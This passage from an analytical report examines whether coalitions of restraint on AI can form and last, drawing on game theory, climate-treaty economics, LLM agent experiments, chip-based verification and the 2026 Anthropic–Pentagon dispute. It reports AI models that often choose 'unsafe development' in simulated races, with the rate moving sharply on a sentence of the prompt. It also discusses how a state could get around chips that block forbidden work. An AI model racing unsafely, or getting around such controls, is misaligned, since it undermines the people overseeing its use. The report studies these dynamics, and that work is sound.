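Even where the averages are close, people's play was more varied than the models'. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, whereas the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two of them. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That is close to what would earn a pair of players the most, so choosing "unsafe" often in this game isn't necessarily reckless.

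When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk instead of averse to it, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, which the experimenters had measured beforehand, had almost no connection with how they played. A firm that lets an AI model make its competitive decisions may therefore influence the race more through a sentence in the prompt than through its choice of model.

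The human experiment had only two players per race, but Pham and colleagues also ran larger races with two of the OpenAI models. In races of three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors. Some of the models may not have followed the game at all. In a separate check, the older, smaller model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

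### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write selfish or public-spirited strategies in words, then turn them into programs. They then simulated 512 users whose programs played in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds. A program could see only how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds. Users tended to switch to the model and attitude of others who were earning more.

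The table shows where the populations ended up, with 0% as the worst total payoff possible in each game and 100% as the best.

| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that doubles every contribution | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Fund that needs half the group to contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
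| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups did much worse in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that a group of four will sometimes, by chance, consist entirely of public-spirited programs, which then do so well that other users copy them. That almost never happens in a group of 64, where selfish programs nearly always have others to exploit.

However, part of the collapse comes from how the payoffs are divided. The first fund doubles each contribution and splits it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it paid in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. This is the same assumption as in the banking game where all the banks share a fixed harm. If contributors had received the same return at both sizes, the collapse in the larger groups might have been smaller.

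Willis and colleagues also mixed selfish and public-spirited programs in fixed proportions, without letting users switch. In the doubling fund, total payoffs for the Claude and GPT programs dropped sharply when the public-spirited share was around 40%. That game has no threshold in its rules, since every contribution adds the same amount. The drop seems to have arisen because many programs cooperated only if enough others had done so in the previous round. A few more restrainers can therefore matter a great deal even when harm builds up steadily, as long as other players' choices depend on how many there are.

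Language models cooperate well in some games and poorly in others. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games, usually with ten players. In a game where the lowest effort decides everyone's payoff, 64% of the results were close to the best possible, though human players tend to slide toward low effort. In a game about contributing to shared funds, only 2.4% of the results were close to the best possible. Group size made no clear difference, but Kumar and colleagues tried only a narrow range of sizes.

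### From the laboratory to firms and states

These games are good at testing whether an incentive works as theorists expect. Barrett and Dannenberg's students understood the rules and could announce their plans, but their groups still failed when they didn't know the threshold. Governments in the same position should expect the same trouble. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries accepted a limit of 2°C on global warming and then pledged cuts that almost guaranteed they would miss it. That fits their experiment, though countries, unlike the students, also differ in wealth and in how much warming will hurt them.

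The percentages don't carry over in the same way. A regulator can't infer what share of banks would report a fault from the fact that a fifth of students will pay €5 to help a hundred strangers. Firms can sign contracts and watch one another for years, whereas Kopányi-Peuker's subjects made a single decision among strangers. Spiller and Bolle found that the size of the payoffs didn't affect behavior in their four-player threshold games, contrary to most earlier experiments. But their payoffs were small, and it would be rash to assume the same holds for the profits of an AI company.

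### Finding out whether a threshold exists

Restrainers would need to know the threshold quite precisely. Suppose the craft of judging loans needs either three banks or four, with equal probability, and its loss would still cost each bank 5. If four banks keep their officers, any one of them can drop out and save 3 while adding a 50% chance of losing 5, an expected cost of only 2.5. The same is true for each of the three that remain. Once one of those drops out, the craft is certain to be lost, and the last two have no reason to keep their officers. All four would keep their officers only if the loss were more than 6. With ten equally likely thresholds instead of two, the loss would have to be more than 30.

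People can create a known threshold by writing it into an agreement, as with the pledge that takes effect after three signatures. Finding an existing threshold is harder. Regulators in several countries could plant harmless errors in the loan models that banks share, and record how long it takes anyone to notice as banks dismiss their officers. If the delay grew steadily, there would be no threshold, and each bank that kept its officers would help a little. If the delay hardly changed for years and then jumped when a similar number of banks in each country still had officers, countries still above that number would know how many such banks they needed. If the jump came at three banks in one country and thirty in another, it would show that a threshold exists, but a third country still wouldn't know its own.

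Nobody can run that test on a harm that can't be undone, such as the release of an extremely dangerous AI system, because the first clear observation would be the disaster itself. Developers can test weaker systems and extrapolate, but this will leave a range of possible thresholds, and the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment failed when they faced such a range. For cases like this, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving each country a reason to join that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

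## Whether a small coalition can hold together and grow

A coalition tends to stay small if avoiding harm is its members' only incentive to belong. Once enough banks keep their loan officers, any one of them can dismiss its own and still benefit from the others' restraint. Economists studying cartels, which have the same problem, worked out how large such a group can become.

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) describes cartels in which some firms sell less to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at the higher price. The outsiders always earn more than the members. George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, whose promoters could expect every encouragement from other firms "except participation".

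A cartel can still last, because a firm that leaves also pushes down the price, and in a small industry the lower price may cost the firm more than it gains by leaving. d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A group that meets both conditions is a *self-enforcing coalition*. With a finite number of identical firms, such a cartel always exists, but it may be small. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has 4 firms or 400.

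### Why greater harm can mean a smaller coalition

Suppose some of the ten banks form a coalition and decide together. They keep their officers only if that leaves them no worse off as a group, and they reconsider whenever a member leaves. Each bank still gains 3 by delegating, and each act of delegation does h in harm, which all ten share. When one member restrains, it gives up 3 and spares the m members m × h/10 between them. The coalition therefore restrains if

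m × h/10 ≥ 3

At h = 5, that takes six members. In a coalition of seven, each member loses 1.5. If one leaves, the other six carry on, so the leaver gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1, which is better than losing 1.5 by staying.

A member of a group of six can't count on the others in this way. If it left, each remaining member's restraint would cost 3 and save the five members only 2.5 in total, so they would dismiss their officers too, and every bank would finish at −2. A member that stays also gets −2, but staying is better if h is even slightly above 5. Each of the four outsiders finishes at 1 and would drop to −1.5 by joining, so the coalition stops at six. Apart from the tie, the smallest group that gains by restraining, Schelling's k, is also the only one that lasts.

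At h = 12, three members are enough:

| | h = 5 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's result if all delegate | −2 | −9 |
| Size of the stable coalition | 6 | 3 |
| Each member's result | −2 | −8.4 |
| Each outsider's result | 1 | −5.4 |
| Total gain from the coalition | 12 | 27 |
| Total gain if all ten restrained | 20 | 90 |
| Share of the possible gain | 60% | 30% |

The coalition shrinks when the harm is greater because its members become more dependable. At h = 12, restraint is in the interest of three banks by themselves, so a fourth can leave and expect them to continue. Outsiders also get all or nearly all of the gain the coalition produces (12 of 12 at h = 5, and 25.2 of 27 at h = 12).

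Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties on shared natural resources, where no outside authority can enforce the terms. He used one model in which countries settle membership and terms once, and another in which they deal with one another indefinitely. In both, he found that a treaty can do little when many countries share the resource. Some models allow large coalitions, but these achieve little. Economists call this the paradox of cooperation, as Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022) explain in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*.

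Barrett's result about numbers fits the version of the banking game in which each act of delegation lowers every bank's payoff by a fixed 0.5. There too, six banks form a stable coalition, however many others exist. The coalition secures 60% of the possible gain when there are ten banks in total, but only 6% when there are a hundred.

*Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) derives an exact limit on coalition size in a common model of pollution. The model's benefits and damages are quadratic, so each extra ton a country emits brings it slightly less benefit than the last and does slightly more damage. The coalition chooses its emissions first, and the outsiders respond. With more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four signatories, and their welfare is then close to the lowest it would be at any coalition size. The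 limit of four depends on the model's particular benefit and damage curves, and nobody has worked out the equivalent curves for AI.

### Attempts to get a larger coalition

Economists have spent three decades trying to modify these models so that they predict larger coalitions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) lists the main additions, including payments between countries, concern for reputation, links to other agreements, punishments and more modest targets. Modest targets attract members because they give up less by joining, as with the White House Accord.

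Differences between countries don't necessarily make coalitions larger or more effective. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, modelled countries that differ in how much pollution hurts them and found that stable coalitions were no larger. The differences could even break up an agreement that would have lasted among identical countries. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions form, but only by including countries that contribute little.

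A rule that requires everyone to take part works only if the members believe that one withdrawal would end the agreement. Suppose the ten banks sign a pledge that lapses as soon as one of them withdraws. At h = 5, each bank gets 0 by staying and −2 by leaving if the pledge then lapses, so all ten stay if they believe it would. But if one did leave, the other nine would lose only 0.5 each by keeping their officers, against 2 each by dismissing them. They would be better off signing a new pledge without the leaver, who would finish at 2.5. A bank that expects this will leave. Barrett's model of repeated dealings excludes such threats by allowing only renegotiation-proof punishments, which the countries that must carry them out wouldn't prefer to replace with something milder.

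Grabisch and colleagues instead add a penalty for leaving, such as a damaged reputation. In their example, pollution harms three countries out of four, and countries join or leave one at a time. Without a penalty, only pairs of harmed countries are stable, and by the paper's figures a pair secures about a third of what all four could gain together. With a penalty of at least 1.424, no country wants to leave any group, and an agreement among all four also becomes stable. That penalty is large, nearly a third of what the unharmed country earns on its own.

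Even then, countries that consider only their next move stop at a pair 81% of the time, because a cost of leaving gives outsiders no reason to join. All four join only if the unharmed country goes first, after which each of the others gains by following. Grabisch and colleagues argue that countries that look further ahead should take this route, since the method they use to share the gains leaves nobody worse off. In an AI treaty, the equivalent would be for a government that expects no harm from AI to sign before the worried ones, which is hard to imagine without some payment.

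### Penalties for staying out

A *club penalty* is a cost, such as a tariff or loss of market access, that a coalition imposes on outsiders. It gives outsiders a reason to join and members a reason to stay. At h = 5, a bank that joins gives up 3 and spares itself 0.5 in harm, so it joins if the penalty exceeds 2.5. At h = 12, joining spares the bank 1.2 in harm, so a penalty above 1.8 is enough.

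A small coalition may be unable to impose a penalty large enough to make outsiders join. Suppose each member refuses to do business with outsiders, without losing anything itself, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. At h = 5, the six members impose a penalty of 3, and all the outsiders join. At h = 12, the three members can impose only 1.5, so nobody joins. One more member would raise the penalty to 2, and the remaining outsiders would join. Greater harm lowers the penalty needed, but it also leaves fewer members to impose it.

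*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tests penalties on non-members in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Club members set a minimum price on each ton of carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Each region considers only its own economic interest, and Nordhaus looks for a club whose membership no group of regions would gain by changing.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions in the club |
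|---|---|---|
| $12.50 to $100 | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 or 3% is enough to bring every region in, but at $100 even 10% isn't, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of facing a tariff stays the same. This is discouraging for AI, because if restraint means giving up a chance of lasting dominance, a tariff that works well for moderate cuts in pollution may be far too small.

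Nordhaus's result depends on outsiders not retaliating. In one example, the other rich countries have formed a club with a price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff. This $52.3 billion difference has two sources. The United States avoids $15.6 billion in losses from the members' tariffs, and it gains $36.7 billion by charging tariffs itself, since a small tariff can force foreign sellers to lower their prices.

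If retaliation wiped out the $36.7 billion, the United States would still gain $7.4 billion by joining. If retaliation cost it a further $7.4 billion, it would have no reason to join.

The tariffs would also probably conflict with existing trade treaties. Nordhaus wants governments to amend those treaties to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, though he warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage a trading system that took decades to build. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that powerful trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer provides some precedent for such restrictions, since it limited trade with countries that stayed outside it.

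Penalties are weakest against outsiders that depend little on the club or would find it expensive to join. Across the 40 combinations of carbon price and tariff that Nordhaus tested, Canada joined in 88% and the European Union in 83%, compared with 63% for China and 53% for India. A club could therefore attract most countries but not the ones whose restraint matters most.

### Chips and markets as AI penalties

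In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an AI club. An international organization would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager's group suggests regulating models trained with more than 10^24 operations.

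Both restrictions could be conditions of certification. This would help with a problem the banking example leaves out, that a member may prefer to keep trading with outsiders while the others punish them. A member that kept trading would lose its own certificate and face the same restrictions. But the organization would have to be willing to take a certificate away from a powerful member, which might be the main supplier of chips.

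Unlike a tariff, an embargo on chips can reduce the danger directly, because an outsider with fewer chips can train fewer dangerous models. But the sellers lose sales, whereas Nordhaus's tariffs are profitable for the countries that charge them. Chip companies would press for exceptions, and a government that granted one would gain business at the other members' expense.

The threat of an embargo also weakens once a government has imposed one. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If those restrictions would continue whether or not China joined a coalition, they give it no reason to join. An offer to lift them would give it a reason, but China could keep the chips it had bought if it later left. The embargo hasn't kept Chinese developers far behind. A long embargo also encourages a large country to build its own chip industry, which makes it less vulnerable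 to the threat.

A country that depends on foreign chips and customers is easier to persuade to join. It might still stay out if it expected to attract the business that members gave up, and the penalty would then have to outweigh that profit too.

### When leaving brings a lasting lead

A country that leaves a climate agreement adds to pollution while it is away, but the agreement can survive. The Paris Agreement did so when the United States left, rejoined soon afterwards and later gave notice that it would leave again. However, a country that left an AI agreement for a year might return with a lead that no other country could close, or see no need to return.

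Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, examine this temptation in a game between two rival powers. They are interested in AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has computed or stop it from doing forbidden work. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. If either of them secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out, and both start to race. Winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability d. If the power that cheated first wins with probability p when there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as

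W × (1 − d) × p < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, W = 1.5 and d = 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only for a power with more than a 74% chance of winning. They think fast detection could keep the chance well below that, because a power whose rival catches it cheating at once has hardly any head start and wins about half the time.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning. The last column below converts each chance into a head start over a single rival, using the formula from Gan's model of racing labs and Gan's assumed figure for how much a head start helps.

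| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Cheating pays above this chance of winning | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 11 months |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 14 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 3 months |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 14 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | None |

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, inspectors have more than a year to catch a cheat if winning is worth 1.5, but three months if it is worth 2. If winning is worth 3, even a power that thinks it will probably lose would break the agreement. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't measure how much a government values dominance, which the government itself may not know.

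Fear of catastrophe, by contrast, discourages cheating. At W = 1.5, if the chance of catastrophe is above a third, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a power that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at two thirds, which doesn't follow from their condition. They also note that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, so losing the race is less bad than their game assumes. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the 74% in their example would fall to 68%.

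If the chips only report violations, both powers can switch to racing as soon as the agreement fails. That limits the cheater's advantage but makes the race sudden and dangerous. Chips that block forbidden work prevent most cheating, but a power that found a way around the block would be racing against a rival whose chips were still locked.

In one design, the chips stop working unless all the major powers regularly approve an update. A power that left the agreement would then lose the use of its own chips, which is a much stronger deterrent than a damaged reputation. But a power that had secretly unlocked its chips could refuse to approve the next update and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the powers extend the old approval without the others' approval, although this makes it easier for a few of them to keep using old rules in secret.

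### How much notice to give

States can also leave openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. The agreement would last five years, while a new organization worked out when the cap could safely rise. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

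The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest any leading data center has been built so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could be free to respond by the time it finished. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

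The four-month notice period also protects the members that stay, because they can use it to prepare to resume their own training. This reduces the leaver's head start and makes leaving less attractive. But all of them may prepare, so a single member that gave notice because it misread what an outsider was building could set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, even if it later decided to stay.

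Past treaties suggest that the effect of a departure depends on who leaves:

- North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and no other member has followed.
- The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It had only one partner, Russia, so nothing remained of the treaty.
- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and notice from any one member would end it for all of them within two years. Japan gave that notice.

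An AI agreement would probably survive losing a country with few chips, as long as others didn't supply that country, but it would be much less likely to survive losing either the United States or China. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, which by Gan's formula gives the United States a 63% chance of winning a race against China. In Aarne and Petrie's game, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, those odds don't make racing attractive if winning is worth 1.5, but they do if it is worth 2. If it is worth 2, the United States wouldn't sign unless China offered it something extra, such as a larger share of the benefits of AI.

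### Evidence that an AI coalition would last

Members have little reason to leave an agreement that doesn't require them to give anything up, so a long-lasting agreement with many signatories would be weak evidence that a coalition practicing restraint can hold together and grow. This evidence would be stronger only if there were also signs that the agreement was restraining its members, such as training runs that they had planned and financed but canceled because of it.

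A coalition's internal stability is tested when a member is tempted to leave, for example because it has discovered a training method that promises a six-month lead, or because an outsider has caught up. If the member kept to the limit even though it could break it with little risk of discovery, that would be better evidence of stability than several years without such a temptation. A stockpile of unregistered chips would be evidence of instability, even if its owner hadn't yet used them.

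It would also matter why the members stayed. If they stayed only because the American government threatened them with sanctions, the coalition might not outlast the next election. If the threat lapsed temporarily and some members kept up their restraint, they would evidently have had other reasons. To judge whether the coalition could grow, it would help to know whether outsiders joined after members refused to sell them something, and whether members kept refusing once it began to cost them money.

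Governments could test detection before they relied on it. A member could build a decoy data center, tell only a few officials, and see how long the other members' inspectors took to find it. If inspectors found several decoys within a few weeks each, a cheat could expect little head start. If they took eight months, the agreement might hold between governments that valued winning at 1.5 but would already have failed between governments that valued it at 2.

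## How much of the restrained activity moves to others

A coalition can keep every promise and still achieve little if outsiders take over what its members have given up. If seven of the ten banks keep their loan officers, borrowers in a hurry can go to the other three, which will then approve more loans without supervision than before. *Leakage* is the share of the activity given up by restrainers that moves to others:

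leakage rate = outsiders' increase ÷ restrainers' reduction

Suppose the seven banks together make 100 fewer unsupervised loans a day. If the other three make 20 more as a result, the leakage rate is 20% and the restraint still removes 80. At 100% leakage the restraint removes nothing, and at 120% it leaves 20 more unsupervised loans a day than before. That could happen if the extra business let the three banks cut their prices and attract people who wouldn't otherwise have borrowed.

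Leakage also raises the number of banks that must restrain before restraint pays. In the basic game, m restrainers spare each bank m × h/N in harm. If a share L of what they give up moves to outsiders, they spare each bank only m × (1 − L) × h/N, and they come out ahead when

m > gN/(h(1 − L))

With g = 3 and h = 5, the results for ten banks are:

| Leakage rate | Effect of a cut of 100 | Banks that must restrain before they gain |
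|---|---|---|
| −20% | 120 fewer | 6 |
| 0% | 100 fewer | 7 |
| 20% | 80 fewer | 8 |
| 40% | 60 fewer | All 10 |
| 100% | No change | All 10 |
| 120% | 20 more | All 10 |

All ten banks can gain by restraining themselves together, whatever the leakage rate, because no outsider is left to take the business. A rate of 40% is therefore enough to make a common rule necessary in this game, even though restraint by a few banks would still remove most of the harm those banks cause.

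The leakage rate is measured in loans, and harm may leak at a different rate. If 60 of the 100 loans move to a lender whose model does twice as much damage per loan, the number of unsupervised loans falls, but total harm rises by 20% of the harm originally cut.

### Routes for leakage

Activity moves most simply when customers switch, as when borrowers change banks or banks change AI suppliers. A bank can also keep its customers but move the work, for instance by having a subsidiary in a country with laxer rules approve the loans. Staff and capital can move too. If a lab stops its most ambitious research, some of its researchers may leave for a rival and take what they know with them, and investors may follow. Moving those researchers to safety work, as Irving suggests, would partly prevent this.

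Restraint can also make computing power cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a lab cancels an order for 100,000 chips, and each 1% fall in the price leads other buyers to take 3,000 more chips and manufacturers to make 1,000 fewer. The price falls by 25% and other buyers take 75,000 of the chips, so the leakage rate is 75%. If the factories would run at full capacity even at the lower price, all 100,000 chips go to someone else. A lab that kept buying chips and used them for safety research or for serving customers would avoid this leakage.

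Finally, rivals may change their own plans. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) found that when countries don't cooperate and one cuts its pollution further than its own interest requires, the others pollute more in response, which cancels part of the cut.

An invented example with two countries shows why. For each country, an extra unit of pollution is worth 30 minus its own current emissions, and does damage equal to the two countries' combined emissions. Each country emits 10, since an extra unit is then worth 20 and does 20 in damage. If one country cuts to 4, combined emissions fall to 14, so an extra unit now does the other country 14 in damage but is still worth 20. That country expands to 13, where an extra unit's worth and damage are both 17. The cut of 6 has led to an increase of 3, a leakage rate of 50%.

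Restrained activity doesn't move to others in the basic banking game, where each act of delegation does the same damage however many others there are. It could in AI if one lab's pause made the remaining labs feel safer about going fast.

Hoel also found that if countries go on to negotiate, a unilateral cut can leave total pollution higher than it would have been without the cut. A country that has already committed to a cut has less to offer in exchange for cuts by others. This is another reason for a lab or a government to make its pause conditional.

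Rivals can also respond by restraining themselves, which makes the leakage rate negative. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, when one lab cuts its capability research by 50 percentage points, its rivals cut theirs by a combined 30, so the leakage rate is −60%. Rivals may also copy a cautious practice once somebody has shown that it works.

### What happened with carbon

Economists have studied leakage most thoroughly in climate policy, where a carbon price in one region may push polluting production elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that cap emissions and make firms hold tradable permits for what they emit.

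Estimates of the leakage rate in the 25 modelling studies with comparable figures range from about −8% to 90%. The average is 27%, which would leave almost three quarters of a cut intact. This average is higher than in earlier reviews, partly because Chen and colleagues include models of single industries, which tend to show more leakage.

Larger coalitions have lower leakage, with the estimated leakage rate falling by nearly five percentage points for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that a scheme covers. In one model in the review, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% when China joins the European Union's efforts. The price of carbon has hardly any effect on the estimates.

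Studies of actual policies give a different picture from the models:

| Where leakage might appear | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | No clear effect |
| Electricity from neighboring American states | 4 | A small rise in coal power outside the scheme, and a larger but very uncertain rise in other power |
| Transfers within a company | 4 | No clear effect on average, though some Chinese firms shifted emissions to sister companies |
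| Investment | 4 | A clear shift away from regulated regions |

The lack of an effect on trade is encouraging, but most of that evidence comes from the EU scheme's early years, when governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits and so little reason to move. The results on investment are more worrying for AI. Investment shifted even under China's trial schemes, where carbon cost about $5 a ton, and in Europe it shifted more in industries that need less fixed capital and can relocate easily. A study of only the first year or two of sales would miss new plants built elsewhere.

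In one model that Chen and colleagues discuss, leakage is 42% when American power plants replace coal with gas. But the United States also exported more of its unused coal, and gas production rose worldwide. Together these might push total leakage above 100%. In Japan, however, companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at their unregulated sites, perhaps because they had learned to use energy more efficiently.

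The best-known remedy is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods such as steel, cement and aluminum. The charge reduces what foreign producers gain by avoiding the EU's carbon price. In the models, border charges lower leakage by about eight percentage points. They can't remove all of it, because they don't stop fuel from getting cheaper in the rest of the world.

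The equivalent for lending would be a rule that covers every loan to a local borrower, wherever the bank or its computers are. A bank couldn't avoid the rule by moving the approval abroad. But the regulator would have to rely on a foreign bank's records to tell whether an officer had really considered the application.

### Why software may leak more than steel

Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it far adds a lot to its price, and a steel mill takes years to build. But a loan application can be sent to another country at almost no cost, and a bank can often switch AI models by changing some software. The best models from several companies are also close in ability, so a customer may lose little by switching suppliers.

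Large organizations switch more slowly than this suggests. They have to reconnect their systems, retrain staff and check that the new model is secure. Software changes at the Pentagon can take many months, according to an expert quoted in Scientific American, and any replacement has to pass strict reviews before it is used on a classified system. An AI supplier may also lack the computing power to take on a rival's customers at once. These obstacles delay leakage, but once a customer has done the work of switching, it has little reason to switch back.

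### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After thousands of Google employees protested the company's involvement, Google decided in June 2018 not to renew its contract, which expired in 2019.

The program continued without Google. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the data company Palantir came to run the program's main platform, the Maven Smart System, and later added Anthropic's Claude to it to sort and analyze information. Google also returned to military AI. By July 2025, it was one of four companies the Pentagon had chosen to develop AI for national security, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

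Google's departure may have delayed the work or made it worse for a year or two, so the program's survival doesn't establish that leakage was 100%. Calculating a rate would require knowing how much footage the Pentagon analyzed with AI each year and how much it would have analyzed if Google had stayed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute is much better documented. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. This instruction and the dates below come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms, and it refused on February 26.

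In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not allow. The first was mass surveillance of people in the United States. He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI, which can combine records the government buys legally into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, because he considered current models too unreliable for this. He was willing to continue all other work, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

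OpenAI announced its own agreement two days later. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI accepts use for "all lawful purposes" but lists three things its technology must not do: conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically. The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

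These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the contract is looser on weapons. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI's main answer is that such weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement doesn't provide. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that forbids deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with commercially bought data, the practice Amodei had described four days earlier. His refusal may have helped tighten a rival's terms, which would be the opposite of leakage, though OpenAI already opposed mass surveillance.

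It is somewhat unclear what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. Biddle obtained a contract document that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says the wording comes from a draft it rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

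In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no prohibited uses, though the contracts may prohibit some.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the same article, he claimed that users of the Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Michael was defending his department's decision, so his account of user satisfaction deserves caution. The Pentagon had planned to finish the move by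 the end of August, and 정 reports that it missed that date because Claude was built into so many systems.

This 90% shows how replaceable a leading AI supplier is. Even in an organization known for slow software changes, rivals took over most of Anthropic's work within about six months of the order to remove it. But the figure isn't the leakage rate of Anthropic's restraint, because the work moved when the customer removed Anthropic, and nearly all of it was work Anthropic wanted to keep.

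The leakage rate for the two forbidden uses depends on whether the Pentagon wanted them. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either (Fortune, 2026). If that is true, Anthropic's refusal prevented nothing at the time, so there was no activity to move to other suppliers. If it isn't, the rate depends on what the new suppliers allow in practice, which outsiders can't see on a classified network.

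The refusal also brought a penalty, which ordinary leakage does not involve. In March, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and military contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion two to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

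A large customer can therefore penalize a supplier that shows restraint, much as a climate club penalizes countries outside it. Other suppliers will notice the penalty and may accept terms they would otherwise have resisted. If they do, the penalty causes more leakage than the loss of one supplier's services would.

Anthropic has also refused customers whom the government didn't want it to serve. Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He doesn't say what those companies used instead. Chinese models are only months behind, so many of the companies could probably replace Claude for ordinary work. The lost revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much AI use Anthropic prevented.

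### Measuring leakage from delegation

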